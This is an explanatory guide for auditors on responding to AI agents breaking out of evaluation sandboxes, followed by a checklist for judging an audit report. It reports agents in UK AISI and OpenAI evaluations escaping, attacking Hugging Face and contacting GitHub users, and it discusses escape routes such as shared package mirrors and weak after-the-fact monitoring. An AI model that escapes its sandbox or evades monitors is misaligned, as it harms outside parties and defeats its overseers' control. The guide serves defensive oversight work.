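1. **Stop.** The auditor stops every run that shares a machine, login or service with the suspect one. Besides ending its runs, UK AISI isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after an alert in June, and its agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

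2. **Preserve.** Staff disconnect the affected machines from the network before deleting anything, then copy their disks, memory and logs to storage that the machines could never write to. Switching a machine off first would erase its memory, which may hold the only trace of a running program. They also save the network gateway's records.

3. **Revoke credentials.** A stolen key still works from elsewhere after the sandbox is offline, so this can't wait until the copying is finished. The auditor should revoke every credential the compromised machine could reach, including those for which there is no sign of misuse.

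4. **Rebuild.** The auditor starts from software images that predate the compromise, installs current security updates and discards shared caches, which may hold files that agents left behind. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package service in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The auditor should also work out how the agent got in. If nobody knows, the rebuilt system probably has the same weakness.

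5. **Re-run.** Results are suspect from the earliest time the compromise could have begun, which at UK AISI was three days before the alert. The institute reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. An auditor should withdraw the affected scores and repeat those tests on the rebuilt system.

6. **Notify.** The auditor tells the model's supplier, other clients whose material was within reach, and any outsiders the agent contacted or attacked. UK AISI informed GitHub before it published, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had contacted. Outsiders need specific details, such as times, accounts and network addresses, so that they can search their own records.

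7. **Publish.** UK AISI published its report a week after the alert, together with a longer technical account. On 23 October, UK AISI followed this with an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. An early report helps other auditors check for the same weakness. It will probably contain mistakes, so later versions should say what has changed.

A false alarm only interrupts some runs and takes a few hours of staff time, so it is usually better to stop on suspicion, even though many alerts will turn out to be harmless.

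### A checklist for judging an audit

People who rely on an audit usually can't inspect the auditor's machines, but they can ask for evidence about each stage of the work. Suppose a hospital group wants an open-weight model to maintain its appointment software. Its auditor reports that the model solved 312 of 400 coding tasks (78%) and did not try to leave its sandbox.

According to the report, the auditor downloaded safetensors weights from the developer's public page, recorded their hashes and loaded them with remote code off on a disposable machine. The model's commands ran in a micro virtual machine with that week's security updates, and a reference solution passed every task there. The auditor told the model in the prompt that there was no internet access. Staff tried to open one website from inside the sandbox and failed, but the sandbox could also reach a package mirror that other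 projects used, and nobody tested that connection. The auditor scored the answers on fresh machines. An AI grader read all 312 passes and flagged six, which staff judged genuine. A week after the last run, another AI reviewer searched the transcripts for escape attempts. The developer paid for the audit, and the report lists two changes it asked for.

| Question | Evidence to look for | What the report offers | Verdict |
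|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the model that people will use? | Source and hashes that match the deployed version | Public download with hashes | Pass |
| Could its files run code on valuable machines? | Safe format, remote code off, disposable machine | All of these | Pass |
| Does the isolation suit the test? | Type of sandbox and date of its updates | Micro virtual machine, updated that week | Pass |
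| Did anyone test the network from inside? | Results for direct connections, name lookups and every shared service | One website; mirror untested | Fail |
| Were keys and answers out of reach? | Where the auditor kept them | No information | Unclear |
| Could the model solve the tasks as intended? | A reference solution run in the same sandbox | Passed all 400 | Pass |
| Did the prompt set limits as instructions? | Its exact wording | A claim about the network | Fail |
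| Could someone stop a run in time? | Live monitor, person on duty, number of runs stopped | A search one week later | Fail |
| Could the model alter its score or the log? | Fresh scoring machine, log outside the sandbox | Fresh machine; no information on the log | Unclear |
| Did people read enough passes? | A random sample that includes unflagged passes, and the grader's error rates | Six flagged passes | Fail |
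| Did anything go wrong? | A clear statement, with affected results withdrawn | No statement | Unclear |
| Who could influence the report? | Client, restrictions, redactions and outside reviews | Client and requested changes | Pass |

Each answer bears on a different claim, so the hospital group shouldn't simply add up the passes. The score of 78% has reasonable support, but two failures weaken it. Agents in other projects could have left solutions in the shared mirror, and nobody read any of the 306 unflagged passes. If six of those were false, reading 120 at random would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor can read such a sample without running the model again.

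The statement that the model never tried to leave its sandbox has almost no support. The evidence is a search of transcripts that the model helped to write, and nobody tested the most likely way out or watched the runs live. If the auditor kept the mirror's logs and the gateway's connection records, it can check them for unexpected traffic. Otherwise it has to repeat the runs with a live monitor and a separate mirror for each run. Until the auditor does one of these, the hospital group should keep the model away from patient records and from any machine with an open internet connection.
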